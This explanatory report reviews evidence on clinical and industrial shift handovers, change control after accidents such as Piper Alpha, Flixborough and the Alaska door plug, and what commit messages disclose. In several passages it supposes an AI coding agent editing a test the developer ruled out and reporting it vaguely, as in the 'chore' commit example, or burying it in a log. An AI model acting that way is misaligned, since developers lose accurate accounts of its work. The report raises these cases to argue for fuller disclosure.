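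In one randomised trial in that review, surgical residents used either a brief, focused handover or a formal one that took about three times as long (20.6 minutes versus 6.7). There were 15.9 adverse events per 100 admissions with the formal handover and 17.5 with the brief one. This difference could be due to chance, though a real reduction of that size would matter to a large hospital. Patients in the formal group went home about nine hours earlier on average.

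Surgery has some of the weakest evidence. Ryan, McHugh and colleagues reviewed 41 studies in *Daily handover in surgery* (2024). Of these, 92.7% were before-and-after studies, mostly local audits or improvement projects, and only two were randomised trials. The average study scored 53.4% on the reviewers' quality scale, and studies from the past ten years scored no better than older ones. Ryan and colleagues conclude that most publications show good handovers improving outcomes. However, hospitals have less reason to publish when a new handover form makes no difference, so the published studies may overstate the benefit.

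The outcomes in these studies can also be ambiguous, because a change in the number of reported adverse events may reflect a change in harm or in how much staff report. After one surgical department introduced a handover meeting and a system for flagging high-risk patients, staff reported 147% more adverse events. Ryan and colleagues list this as an improvement, presumably because staff were disclosing events they had previously kept quiet about or missed. At the 32 I-PASS hospitals, a fall in reported events counted as an improvement. Either interpretation may be right, but the number of reports alone can't confirm it. Similarly, if an AI agent began to disclose fewer deviations, it might be deviating less or reporting less.

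AHRQ still rated the evidence for I-PASS as moderate. The reviewers started from "low" because of the study designs, then raised the rating for several reasons, including a plausible account of how structure should help and the benefits of similar practices in other fields, such as air travel. That is reasonable for judging whether a hospital should adopt I-PASS, but the rating isn't independent evidence that handover practices transfer between fields, because the reviewers partly assumed that they do.

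### The evidence on SBAR

The studies of SBAR are smaller and more varied. AHRQ relied mainly on an earlier review of 11 studies, five of which found significant improvements in patient safety. That review rated the quality of the evidence as low.

A second review, covering 28 studies, examined whether staff follow SBAR after learning it. Large improvements occurred only in classroom studies, and improvements on working wards were small to moderate. Ten of the studies measured patients' outcomes, but none of the ten measured how closely staff followed SBAR. When such a study finds no benefit, nobody can tell whether SBAR failed to help or staff didn't use it.

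A German randomised trial in seven intensive care wards had a better comparison than most. In some periods, doctors used a tablet checklist called ISBAR3, which adds identification, a read-back and a statement of risk to SBAR. In the comparison periods, they used the same tablet with a checklist of less urgent matters, such as the patient's insurance and vaccinations, so the novelty of the device and the knowledge that researchers were watching should have affected both groups. Among 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and readmission to intensive care did not differ significantly, although patients in the ISBAR3 periods had better organ failure scores in the first 24 hours. The doctors had only brief instructions, so the trial tested a checklist without the training that comes with I-PASS.

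Newer work has not settled whether structured handovers reduce harm. *Effectiveness of Nursing Documentation Frameworks (SBAR, SOAP, and PIE)* (Hidalgo Tapia, León Yosa and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies of SBAR and two formats for nursing notes. It concludes that structured formats significantly improve communication and reduce errors. But most of the studies were before-and-after comparisons with a moderate risk of bias. The only two randomised studies tested versions of SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), a format for written notes, so the review contains no randomised evidence about SBAR. It also excluded 14 reports because their full text was not freely available.

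The most recent study, *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compared two periods on three children's wards in China. In the first, nurses used the ward's routine SBAR form. In the second, they used an electronic form that was partly filled in from hospital records and included an early warning score, a number indicating how likely a child is to deteriorate. The share of handovers with an error or omission fell from 17.97% to 6.84%. The share of children who had a nursing adverse event, such as a fall or medication error, fell from 11.17% to 4.72%. Writing the report took less than half as long.

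The nurses used SBAR in both periods, so adopting it can't explain the improvement. The electronic form, the warning score, the extra training or the nurses' growing experience could, and Huang and colleagues say that their design can't separate these. The periods also fell in different seasons, the first from January to March and the second from June to August.

Another problem with the error rate is that the research team based its 20-item checklist on the new form, including the warning score. Nurses in the first period may have lost marks for leaving out information that wasn't on their old form. Someone who measures an AI agent's reports against a new template could make the same mistake by scoring the old reports on questions that nobody had told the agent to answer.

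In the Chinese system, the outgoing nurse checked and corrected the automatically filled report before signing it, and the incoming nurse confirmed it at the bedside. If the report didn't match the child's condition, the outgoing nurse explained the difference and recorded the correction. The incoming nurse therefore checked the report against the patient, whereas a read-back checks it only against what the sender meant.

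The conclusion about SBAR is also worded slightly more strongly in the journal version of the review than in the original report. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* concludes that SBAR "may" improve outcomes and that I-PASS "probably" does. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, states in its summary that both "probably" improve patient safety. It still rates the certainty for SBAR as low, so someone who read only the conclusion would think the evidence was stronger than the reviewers judged it to be.

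### Which part of the bundle works?

The nine-hospital study doesn't show which parts of I-PASS a hospital needs to get the program's benefits, because each hospital introduced the workshops, observation, written form and read-back together. Ryan and colleagues found seven surgical studies that used a mnemonic, but all of them combined it with something else, mostly staff education and a handover tool.

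The first of a few indirect clues comes from the I-PASS team's pilot study at one hospital, where residents used a different mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, whose headings include tasks for the night and possible problems. They also moved their handovers to a quiet room and held them as a team. Errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions, a larger drop than I-PASS later achieved. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single hospital, but it suggests that the particular headings matter less than using a sensible set consistently.

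Another study, listed by Allen-Dicker and colleagues, offers some support for the written tool. An academic hospital introduced an electronic handover tool, with no training recorded among the components, and its rate of medical errors fell by about half. Errors caused by mistakes in the handover fell from 2.47 to 0.95 per 100 patient days. This is consistent with the experiment in which a printed sheet preserved almost all of the information across five handovers. But the study only compared a single hospital before and after it introduced the tool, so other changes there could have contributed.

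Allen-Dicker and colleagues report that studies that made both structural and educational changes found significant improvements more often, which supports combining the parts. But only about four of the 42 studies (9%) made both, and these include the I-PASS team's pilot and nine-hospital studies, so the finding isn't independent support for the team's approach.

The most direct comparison comes from Lee, Terndrup and colleagues (2017), in *A Randomized Cohort Controlled Trial to Compare Intern Sign-Out Training Interventions*. (Sign-out is another American name for a handover.) They randomly divided 52 first-year doctors at one hospital into four teams, and randomly assigned each team to a different hour of training:

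- The first team heard a lecture on good handovers, which its members had already heard when they joined the hospital.
- The second learned I-PASS and practised it in role play, with feedback from senior colleagues.
- The third had a mandate from the senior doctor in charge to explain the tasks they handed over, invite questions, and read the tasks back.
- The fourth chose a problem to solve for themselves. They decided that the day team wasn't giving the night doctor enough guidance on what to do if a patient got worse, and they designed and tested a new procedure.

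Observers used a 17-item checklist to score 563 handovers in the month before the training and 620 four months after it. The lecture changed almost nothing, even though it covered 10 of the items. The I-PASS team improved most at passing on information about patients, the team with the mandate improved most at handing over tasks, and the team that designed its own procedure improved most at preparing the night doctor for what might happen. I-PASS had the best overall score, but its small lead over the team that designed its own procedure could be due to chance.

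The training also seems to have worsened the handover of patient information, where the team with the mandate did about 10 points worse than the lecture team and the team with the home-made procedure did about 13 points worse. Lee and colleagues warn that concentrating on one aspect of a handover may worsen the others.

These findings are suggestive at best. Each kind of training was given to only one team, so the study couldn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the team and its senior doctor. The observers were themselves residents at the hospital, and the study didn't measure errors or harm, beyond noting that no serious incidents occurred. It does show fairly clearly that telling doctors what belongs in a handover had less effect than having them practise it, ordering them to do it, or letting them redesign it.

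AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017), a summary of an earlier analysis, reports that standard handovers pass on more information and improve patients' outcomes, but can take longer and can still leave omissions. Some of those omissions may concern matters that no heading covers. The doctor who skipped Leo's X-ray could conscientiously fill in all five parts of I-PASS without disclosing that he had skipped it. If Lee's result generalises, practice with the existing headings could even draw his attention away from it. A heading such as "Departures from the plan", with "none" required if there were none, would at least prompt him to report it. None of these studies tested such a heading.

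## How do crews in hazardous industries hand over unfinished work?

Crews at refineries, oil platforms and nuclear plants hand over a process while it is still running. The incoming crew can read pressures and levels from instruments, but the instruments may not show that a fitter has removed a part or left a job half done. The outgoing crew has to tell them about such work, much as a doctor has to mention an X-ray he skipped.

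HSE's three elements (preparation, exchange and cross-checking) deal with different ways of losing such a fact. An outgoing operator who prepares can go through the shift's events before his relief arrives, so he depends less on what comes to mind while she waits. During the exchange, she can ask about anything unclear. Afterwards she cross-checks what he told her against the log, the displays and the plant itself, which can reveal something he forgot or an entry he falsified.

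HSE advises crews to hand over face to face, with both people responsible for the result, and to use speech and writing together. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995), which describes the authors' work at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, explains why. Two people talking can find and correct a misunderstanding at once, which they can't do in writing. A written log repeats the message in a second form, which helps the receiver understand it, and she can check it later when her colleague is asleep.

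Feedback matters most when the outgoing and incoming operators understand the state of the plant differently. Operators who have run the same steady process all week may manage with a short one-way message, but someone returning from ten days off probably can't.

*Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) lists the handovers that carry the most risk. They occur after a long absence, between experienced and inexperienced staff, during a process upset, while maintenance continues across the shift change, and when a safety system is out of action. In the last three cases, the plant is not in its normal state. HSE advises managers to plan maintenance to finish within one shift where possible, so that the work does not have to be handed over.

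### Piper Alpha and the missing valve

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American engineering body, summarises the report of Lord Cullen's public inquiry. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018) adds detail about how the platform's staff kept their paperwork.

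The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from the gas. Normally one ran while the other was on standby. Each had a relief valve to protect it from excess pressure. That day pump A was out of service for a repair to its motor coupling, but the repair had not begun.

Fitters had also taken off pump A's relief valve for testing, and almost certainly covered the open pipe with a metal plate that they did not fully tighten. They worked under a second permit to work, the form that authorises a particular job. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety*, the valve was still off when the day shift ended at 18:00. The maintenance team left the job for the next day instead of working overtime. Their supervisor suspended the permit and handed it in without telling the operators what state the job was in.

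At the shift handover, the outgoing crew mentioned the pump repair but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log recorded the valve. The permits for the two jobs didn't refer to each other, and CCPS thinks staff had probably filed them in separate places. Macleod and Richardson write that staff kept suspended permits in the safety office and sorted them by trade, not by location, so an operator looking up pump A there could have missed the valve permit.

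At about 21:45, pump B stopped and the operators couldn't restart it. They knew pump A was out for maintenance but that nobody had started the work, so bringing it back was reasonable. They could not easily have seen that the valve was missing, because it belonged about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres to the side. The inquiry concluded that they probably restarted pump A, and that condensate leaked from the plate and caught fire. The first explosion came at about 22:00.

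This account is a reconstruction, because most of the physical evidence sank and none of the platform's senior managers survived. Cullen called the leak from the plate the most likely cause but left the exact cause open. What the night crew knew is partly inferred from survivors' testimony and from the way the permits worked.

If the reconstruction is right, the valve permit recorded the deviation, but staff had filed the permit where someone deciding about the pump was unlikely to look. The spoken handover was accurate but incomplete, and it may have made matters worse, since an operator who knows of one minor job that hasn't started has a reason to think the pump is usable. An AI agent could mislead a developer in the same way by reporting a trivial unfinished task and recording the edited test only in a log she never opens.

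The company, Occidental, required maintenance staff and operators to inspect the work site together and sign off the permit, which could have caught the omission. But this sign-off came around the shift change, when operators were busy with their own handovers, so maintenance staff took to signing the permit and leaving it in the control room or safety office. Lead operators didn't review suspended permits at the shift change.

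No one locked pump A's isolation valves shut either. Locking them could have stopped the restart even if nobody had passed on the news that a valve had been removed for testing. Many plants also require formal approval for modifications, known as management of change, but removing the valve was maintenance, so workers had to learn of it from the permits, the log and the handover.

A rigger's death on the platform in September 1987 had already exposed weaknesses in both the permit system and the shift handovers. CCPS reports that the company pleaded guilty in a case about a worker's death caused partly by a permit problem, but did not substantively improve the system.

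### Texas City and Buncefield

At BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, liquid overflowed from a vent stack while a distillation tower was in operation. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. *Effective Shift Handover* (Plocher, Yin and colleagues) reports that the root causes investigators identified included a failure to log information and an informal, unstructured handover. A written log and a conversation can each fill gaps left by the other, but at Texas City both were poor.

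The handovers at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, appeared better. On 11 December 2005 a tank there overflowed, and the explosion and fires that followed made the accident a standard case in British safety training. Wilkinson examined the handovers as part of the investigation. The supervisors met face to face, handed over both verbally and in writing, and had displays of the tanks and pipelines available.

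The supervisors had largely designed the log forms themselves, and the pipeline log had no agreed, well-structured section for the busiest of the three pipelines that supplied the depot. When time was short, they passed on information by word of mouth instead of writing it down. They tended to think more about what the next shift needed than about later shifts. No rule required them to check the tank displays together or to repeat and confirm the key facts.

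On the night of the accident, the people in the control room shared a mistaken belief about which pipeline was feeding which tank. Wilkinson and Lardner report that incorrect or inadequate awareness had already lasted across some of the preceding shift changes. The depot's 12-hour shifts may have helped it last, because the same supervisor could hand over the job and take it back half a day later. A returning supervisor needs less explanation, but if he misunderstood the situation earlier, the colleague he briefed may repeat his mistake back to him. An agent that resumes a task from its own earlier notes can repeat its mistakes in the same way.

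The depot's managers had also failed to identify the riskiest handovers. One of these involved a supervisor who had worked independently for only six weeks. On the Saturday, a single supervisor was covering two roles and working for the first time with a relatively new technician.

An investigation of a single accident can't show which of these faults mattered most.

### What crews do when nothing goes wrong

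In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) studied routine handovers using existing field notes from 422 hours of observation at NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and a Toronto ambulance dispatch centre. They looked for signs of 21 handover strategies and found 19 in at least one workplace.

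The two practices the observers never saw were read-back and a fixed order of topics, both central to I-PASS. This doesn't show that either is useless, because the observers had taken their notes for other purposes and may have missed some examples. The crews also had other protections. Every handover the observers watched was a face-to-face conversation with questions, and the incoming person looked over the current state of the system before or during it.

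Several of the strategies could help a receiver discover a deviation. At mission control, the nuclear plants and the railway centre, incoming staff read the recent log entries before the conversation. Nuclear operators also "walk the board", checking the displays and alarms along the control panels. Someone who has done this can ask why a pump is off and compare the answer with what she has just seen. These checks work only if the log or panel contains some trace of the deviation, so they would not have revealed the missing valve on Piper Alpha.

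Listeners can also ask questions to test how sure the sender is. Observers counted 75 questions across 16 mission control handovers. Eight, such as "Do you know that for sure?", were meant to detect errors. The others were used to open a topic, get more detail or confirm that the listener had understood.

The ambulance dispatchers had a map that showed where each vehicle was, so they didn't recite locations. They talked about where the map was wrong and what it couldn't show, such as a broken stretcher. An agent's report could likewise focus on what the diff doesn't show, such as a skipped check. The developer would still need to read the diff.

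Mission controllers also told their successors what they thought about possible changes of plan. In one case, the outgoing controller thought the crew should switch off a power unit with a hydraulic leak during re-entry. Because he explained this, his successor could defend the recommendation if others reopened the decision. Colleagues listened to many of these briefings over an audio system and could correct mistakes. The outgoing controller then stayed for an hour to watch the new one work.

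Mission control had automated logs of changes in sensor data. Patterson and colleagues recommend such logs only as a supplement to a conversation between people, because the logs did not highlight significant changes, unexpected events or non-routine plans. The researchers did not test whether any of the 21 strategies made handovers more effective.

### Handing over a live software incident

In all four workplaces, crews made clear who was in charge. An ambulance dispatcher said that plugging in headphones before a colleague had finished handing over was "almost insulting", because it signalled that the new dispatcher was taking over.

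Software teams face the same problem when an online service fails and the repair takes longer than a shift. Google's published guidance for its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, puts one person in command of the incident. The commander keeps a shared document with the current status, open tasks and a timeline, which several people can edit as they work. The next commander can read it before the handover conversation, and engineers can note temporary measures in it, such as a feature they have switched off.

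The outgoing commander then briefs the successor, explicitly tells them they are now in command, and stays on the call until they clearly accept. The rest of the team also hears who has taken over. The acceptance settles who is responsible, but it doesn't show that the new commander has understood everything in the document. This guidance comes from one company's practice, not a controlled test.

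### How much of this has anyone tested?

Most evidence on industrial handovers comes from accident inquiries and observation, and there are few controlled tests. Like malpractice claims, inquiries leave out equally poor handovers that caused no harm.

Handover advice is similar across industries, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems. Wilkinson and Lardner found that guidance for oil, aircraft maintenance, space missions and hospitals often drew on the same source, Lardner's unpublished 1992 master's thesis and the papers based on it. They conclude that companies need to apply the existing guidance more than they need further research. That is a reasonable view of the Buncefield depot, where the faults were basic. But a crew with only ten minutes for a handover can't learn from untested guidance which parts of it to keep.

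At Grangemouth, Adamson and colleagues watched 15 handovers lasting one to 11 minutes. They looked for behaviours that earlier research had linked to good communication, such as preparing, summarising at the end and taking notes. No handover included all of these behaviours, and a fifth showed no sign of preparation, yet the researchers saw no evidence of misunderstanding. The operators had volunteered and knew they were being watched, and a misunderstanding might have surfaced only later, so their finding is weak evidence that the missing behaviours don't matter.

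Most of the refinery's shift logs were lined diaries that described past events and gave little indication of what might happen next. The refinery later required every log to have headings for safety, maintenance and technical problems, outstanding work, and remarks, along with the writers' signatures. A heading for outstanding work would have given Piper Alpha's maintenance crew an obvious place to write that a relief valve had been removed.

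Plocher and colleagues tested a log of this kind in one of the few controlled experiments. Ten pairs of operators at a South African refinery worked on a simulator. One operator dealt with a power failure or a burst steam line, shut the unit down, and handed over to the other, who had to restart it. Each pair did this once with the refinery's usual log, which had broad headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment", and once with a log that had specific sub-headings. In the second log, operators had to say so if they had nothing to report under a topic.

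Operators recorded 76% of the items that experts expected with the detailed log, compared with 57% with the usual log. Incoming operators recalled 51% of the items instead of 42%, and answered 56% of later questions correctly instead of 49%, but with ten pairs these two differences could easily be due to chance. Handovers with the detailed log took just under five and a half minutes, about 44 seconds longer than with the usual log.

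The experiment had some problems that probably favoured the detailed log. Every pair used the usual log first, so they had more practice with the simulator and the test by the time they used the detailed one. The researchers fixed the order so that the detailed headings wouldn't influence how operators filled in the usual log, and they expected practice to help little because handovers were routine for these operators. A consortium led by Honeywell, whose logging software the operators used, paid for the study.

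The researchers also designed each simulated accident to include at least one event for every heading in the detailed log, so the experiment can't show whether an operator would record a deviation that no heading covers.

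## How does formal change control get departures from a plan recorded?

A log with good headings still depends on the writer noticing that something is worth recording. Change control depends less on this, because the organisation sets a baseline, forbids departures from it without a written record, and makes later steps depend on that record.

A fitter who has no 40 mm pipe may want to depart from his baseline, the signed drawing, by using 50 mm pipe. Under change control, he first writes a request stating the change and the reason for it. Engineers then review the effects, such as whether liquid will move so slowly through the wider pipe that solids settle in it. Someone with the authority to approve the change does so, perhaps only until 40 mm pipe arrives. The fitter installs the pipe, and an inspector compares it with the approved request. Finally, someone corrects the drawing to match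 the plant.

Each step produces the document that starts the next one. The engineers review a change when a request arrives, and the inspector goes to line 4 when an approved change needs her signature. If the fitter installs the 50 mm pipe without a request, the engineers don't review it, the inspector has no reason to visit, and the drawing stays wrong.

### What the law requires in chemical plants and drug factories

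OSHA, the US federal workplace safety regulator, has required plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to control changes since its 1992 rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*. The current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the government's online regulations (eCFR), requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any change, the procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change is needed, and who has to authorise it.

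The employer must also tell affected workers about the change and train them before the plant restarts. If a modification is significant enough to alter the plant's recorded safety information, the employer must do a further review before start-up. That review confirms, among other things, that the equipment matches its design specification.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that satisfies the design specification. A fitter can swap a worn 40 mm pipe for a new one of the same specification without submitting a request, but he needs a request to fit the 50 mm pipe. This keeps routine repairs out of the system. However, someone has to classify each job first, and a worker who wrongly classifies a change as a routine repair may leave no record of that decision.

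The rules for American drug manufacturers leave less to the worker's judgement. Section 211.100 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires staff to document production work as they do it, and states that "Any deviation from the written procedures shall be recorded and justified." Suppose the procedure says to mix a powder for 30 minutes, but the mixer overheats and the operator stops after 20. He has to record the 20 minutes and the reason, even if he is sure the powder is well mixed. Other people can then decide whether the deviation matters.

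Section 211.192 of the same rules requires a quality control unit to review a batch's records before the manufacturer releases the batch. The manufacturer must investigate any unexplained discrepancy, check other batches that the same problem may have affected, and record its conclusions. One such discrepancy is an abnormal yield, which is the amount produced compared with the amount the ingredients should have made. The yield check doesn't depend on the operator's memory or honesty, because if he spills some powder and doesn't report it, the batch may come up short. But it won't reveal the short mixing time, which doesn't change the weight of the batch.

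The process-safety rule requires people to ask before they make a change, while the drug rule requires them to account for a departure after it happens. The agent in the payment example could have asked before editing the forbidden test. A rule like the drug manufacturers' would have required it to record that it had skipped the check and explain why.

### Flixborough

The usual example of uncontrolled change is an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Flixborough Case History* (2005) summarises the official Court of Inquiry's findings. The plant passed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six reactors in a row. When the fifth developed a six-foot crack, staff removed that reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe.

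The original connections were 28 inches wide, but the site only had 20-inch pipe. The temporary pipe also needed bends because the reactors stood at different heights. Staff calculated that it could withstand the normal pressure, but they did not calculate the effect of the forces on the bends. Their only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. They supported the pipe on scaffolding and tested it for leaks at about 130 pounds per square inch, although the pressure could reach about 155 before the system's relief valves opened. Roughly eight weeks later the pipe failed, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people.

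Nobody hid this change; according to Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the plant's managers chose the bypass at a meeting the day after staff found the crack. An honest entry such as "Reactor 5 removed, 20-inch bypass fitted, approved by management" would not have kept the pipe from failing. The works engineer had left and the company had not replaced him, so nobody on site was qualified to check the mechanical design, and staff treated the job as routine plumbing. Flixborough is therefore better evidence for competent review than for disclosure. A formal request could have helped by showing that there was no design to review.

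An earlier change at the plant was harder to recognise. Staff had sprayed the reactor with cooling water to deal with a small leak, and an additive in the water caused the steel to crack. Mundy isn't certain a review would have caught this, since it would have needed both a chemist who understood the water and an engineer who understood corrosion. But there was no review, presumably because spraying water on a leak didn't look like a modification.

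Investigators still disagree about what started the final failure. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* mentions that a fire on a nearby pipe may have ruptured the bypass. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes a theory that water met the hot cyclohexane and suddenly raised the pressure. The start-up that day also departed from the written procedure because the plant was short of nitrogen. The explosion destroyed the control room's records and killed the witnesses who might have known most, so nobody can say how much these departures contributed.

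### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off the left side of the cabin of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through nearly 15,000 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

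NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs how that happened. The bolts were in place when the fuselage arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on 31 August 2023. The next day, Boeing staff recorded defects in five rivets beside the plug. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had to correct them, but its mechanics couldn't reach the rivets until Boeing opened the plug, which required removing the four bolts.

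Boeing's procedure required a removal record for this job, but nobody made one. The record would have cancelled the plug's earlier quality approvals, listed the steps for restoring it, and specified which steps needed an inspector's signature. The plug was opened on the morning of 18 September and closed without the bolts the following evening, when nobody from the door team was on duty.

On 20 September a Boeing inspector gave the final signature for the inspection that had first found the bad rivets. She told investigators that she had checked that every step of the rivet work was signed, which didn't involve looking at the aircraft. By then, wall panels covered the plug. With no removal record, she had no document showing that anyone had opened it, and no one inspected its closure.

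On 6 September a Spirit contract mechanic and a contract inspector recorded that the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing's quality staff recorded the same day that someone had only painted over them. Spirit later said that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. Boeing caught this false claim within a day because its staff had a repair order to check against the aircraft. By contrast, the unrecorded opening went unnoticed for more than three months, until the plug came off. Where records trigger inspections, an omission can therefore be more dangerous than a false claim.

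Boeing had other traces of the work. Staff used an online tracker to ask one another for help, and an entry on 17 September said that if the job needed a removal, someone had to write the record first. The next morning's entry said that a mechanic was opening the door. But the tracker was not part of the aircraft's production records, so the entry didn't lead to an inspection. Like the valve permit on Piper Alpha, it was kept where it couldn't stop the next step. On the evening the plug was closed, workers discussing the cabin interior also texted a photograph of the plug. It shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty.

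A second safeguard also failed. Boeing staff who can't finish a set of tasks can apply a partial sign-off showing what remains. They did this for the original inspection, but signed every step except the last. If they had marked all the steps to be repeated around the plug, someone would have inspected that area again after the rivet work, which the NTSB thinks might have revealed the missing bolts.

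### Why people skip the record

None of the staff who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened the plug or why there was no record. The NTSB therefore can't say what that person was thinking, and explains the error by conditions in the factory that made it more likely.

The NTSB gives most weight to the instruction that told workers when they needed a removal record. The instruction was more than 50 pages long, linked to several others, and contained more exceptions than directions. The NTSB argues that people who struggle with a cumbersome tool tend to choose the easiest option, so a confused worker may wrongly decide that no record is needed.

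The instruction's history supports this. Boeing revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and it was involved in 16 regulatory compliance issues across Boeing's production lines between 2018 and 2023. The executive then in charge of quality said that when staff didn't follow the instruction, Boeing tried to clarify it or add information, which made it more complex. These changes may have made staff less likely to follow it.

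But confusion about the instruction doesn't fully explain this case. All the door workers the NTSB interviewed had made removal records before, and even the least experienced understood that taking out hardware generally required one. The tracker entry also included this requirement. Each person may also have assumed that someone else had written the record, since the person doing the work usually wrote it but a team leader sometimes did.

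Workers had little training in opening door plugs. The factory was producing at least 30 aircraft a month, but its records show plug openings on only six aircraft between the start of 2022 and September 2023. One veteran usually did this work, and he was on leave on both days. The door team learned mainly by working alongside colleagues, and Boeing did not require a list of the tasks they had to master. Staff had more training in the rule about records. They took a course on removals, and Boeing sent reminders, including one on 24 July 2023, eight weeks before the plug was opened. Repeating the rule was not enough, as with the lecture in Lee and colleagues' trial of handover training.

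The evidence that time pressure caused the omission is weaker. Managers escalated the rivet problem twice as the aircraft moved down the production line, but one supervisor decided the job had to wait until the door team returned. Several workers mentioned pressure, and most of them didn't consider it undue. However, they were speaking after the accident, and a few production staff said they feared reprisals. Urgency is better documented at Flixborough, where the inquiry thought the rush to resume production had distracted staff from the hazards.

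We also don't know how often workers skip these records. Boeing found 62 documented occasions since 2018 when staff had opened or removed a plug, each with a removal record, but a search of the records can't find an opening that nobody documented. After the accident, inspections of the other 737-9s found the bolts in place on every aircraft checked, so if there were other unrecorded openings, workers had put the bolts back.

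Boeing has since revised the instruction and changed its software so that only staff with extra training can start a removal record. This may improve the records, but it could also prevent a worker without that training from recording something he has already taken apart. Boeing and Spirit have also designed two safeguards that don't depend on anyone's report. Cords leave removed bolts hanging in view, and devices prevent workers from fitting the wall panels over an unsecured plug. The design was still awaiting certification in May 2025.

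### Does heavier approval make work safer?

Mundy warns that a slow change control process can delay safety improvements and tempt people to bypass it. Some plants therefore have an emergency route, in which competent staff on duty can approve an urgent change quickly and others assess it fully at the first opportunity. This keeps a record of urgent changes, which people might make without recording if they were banned.

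In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed more than 23,000 survey responses collected over four years. They compared how teams approved changes to live software with how fast the teams released changes and how often those changes failed. Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released less often and took longer to put changes into use and to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that used peer review, in which another developer checks the change, or had no approval process performed better overall.

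Critics of outside approval boards argue that a board can't judge a complicated change from a description, whereas a colleague who knows the code often can. They recommend peer review combined with automated tests that reject bad changes. Slow approval can also lead developers to save up changes for one large release, which makes faults harder to find.

A follow-up, the 2019 *State of DevOps* report, found that organisations with heavy approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. That figure is less informative than it looks, because performance was measured partly by how long a change takes to reach users, which includes time spent waiting for approval. The evidence on failure rates is more relevant to safety, and it did not show that outside approval helped.

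These are surveys, so they can't establish that removing approval is harmless. An organisation that has suffered bad failures, or runs systems where failures do serious damage, may be more likely to set up an approval board. If so, the board could be preventing failures even though its teams fail as often as everyone else's. The failure rate also counts a misplaced button and a lost customer database equally. Software teams can often undo a bad release within minutes, which the staff at Flixborough could not do.

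The door plug case suggests that approval before a change matters less than verification after it. Managers spent more than two weeks discussing access to the rivets, which did not protect the aircraft, but a short removal record and an inspection of the bolts probably would have. Boeing's staff discovered the painted rivets while checking another company's work, so an outside check can be useful when the checker examines the work itself.

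The software findings are about approval and give no reason to stop recording changes. A team that uses Git can abolish its approval board and still have a complete diff of every change it commits. An aircraft factory has no automatic record of the bolts a mechanic removes, so its inspectors depend much more on what people write down.

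## Do commit messages and pull-request descriptions say what was changed?

Git can show reviewers every changed line in a diff, so a programmer's message doesn't need to list every change the way a mechanic's removal record does. Reviewers need the message to learn what the diff lacks, such as the reason for the change, and to decide where to look first.

### What a good message contains

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts proposed changes, called patches, by email. Its maintainers may know nothing about a change beyond what the sender wrote. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* therefore asks contributors to describe the problem they are solving, even for a one-line fix. The copy of these rules kept by AlmaLinux, another Linux project, adds that each description should be self-contained, because some reviewers probably never received earlier versions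 of the patch. Contributors should link to the bug report or discussion behind a change, but should also try to make their explanation understandable without it.

Other projects use Conventional Commits, a format that starts every message with the type of change, such as "fix" for a bug fix or "feat" for a new feature. An exclamation mark after the type, or a "BREAKING CHANGE" note at the end, warns that the change may break other people's code. The format links these labels to version numbers, so a program can use them to number the next release. As with replacements in kind at a chemical plant, the warning depends on the author classifying the change correctly.

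The Conventional Commits format for commit messages requires a short description but makes the longer explanation optional, according to Kapeli's unofficial summary. One open-source project at the Apache Software Foundation has a stricter version in which the explanation should include the motivation for the change.

For the payment library, an agent could write this message:

```
chore: update payment library and config
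```

It could also write this one for the same change:

```
build: upgrade the payment library to version 5

The supplier will stop fixing security flaws in version 4 in December.

Version 5 requires a time limit for the bank's reply. Set it to 30
seconds in payments.conf. This figure is a guess.

Version 5 reports a refund as "pending" until the bank confirms it, so this edit changes the refund test to expect "pending" instead of "refunded". The developer ruled out changes to the tests, so the edit needs her approval.

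Not run: the slow check that sends trial payments through the whole
system.
```

The first message is true and would pass an automated check against Conventional Commits, since the format allows "chore" as a type and makes the explanation optional. But it doesn't give the reason for the upgrade and leaves out all three deviations.

### What the diff proves

The diff can confirm some of the second message, but a reader has to take the rest on trust or check it elsewhere.

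| Statement in the message | What the diff shows |
|---|---|
| The library is now at version 5 | The old and new version numbers |
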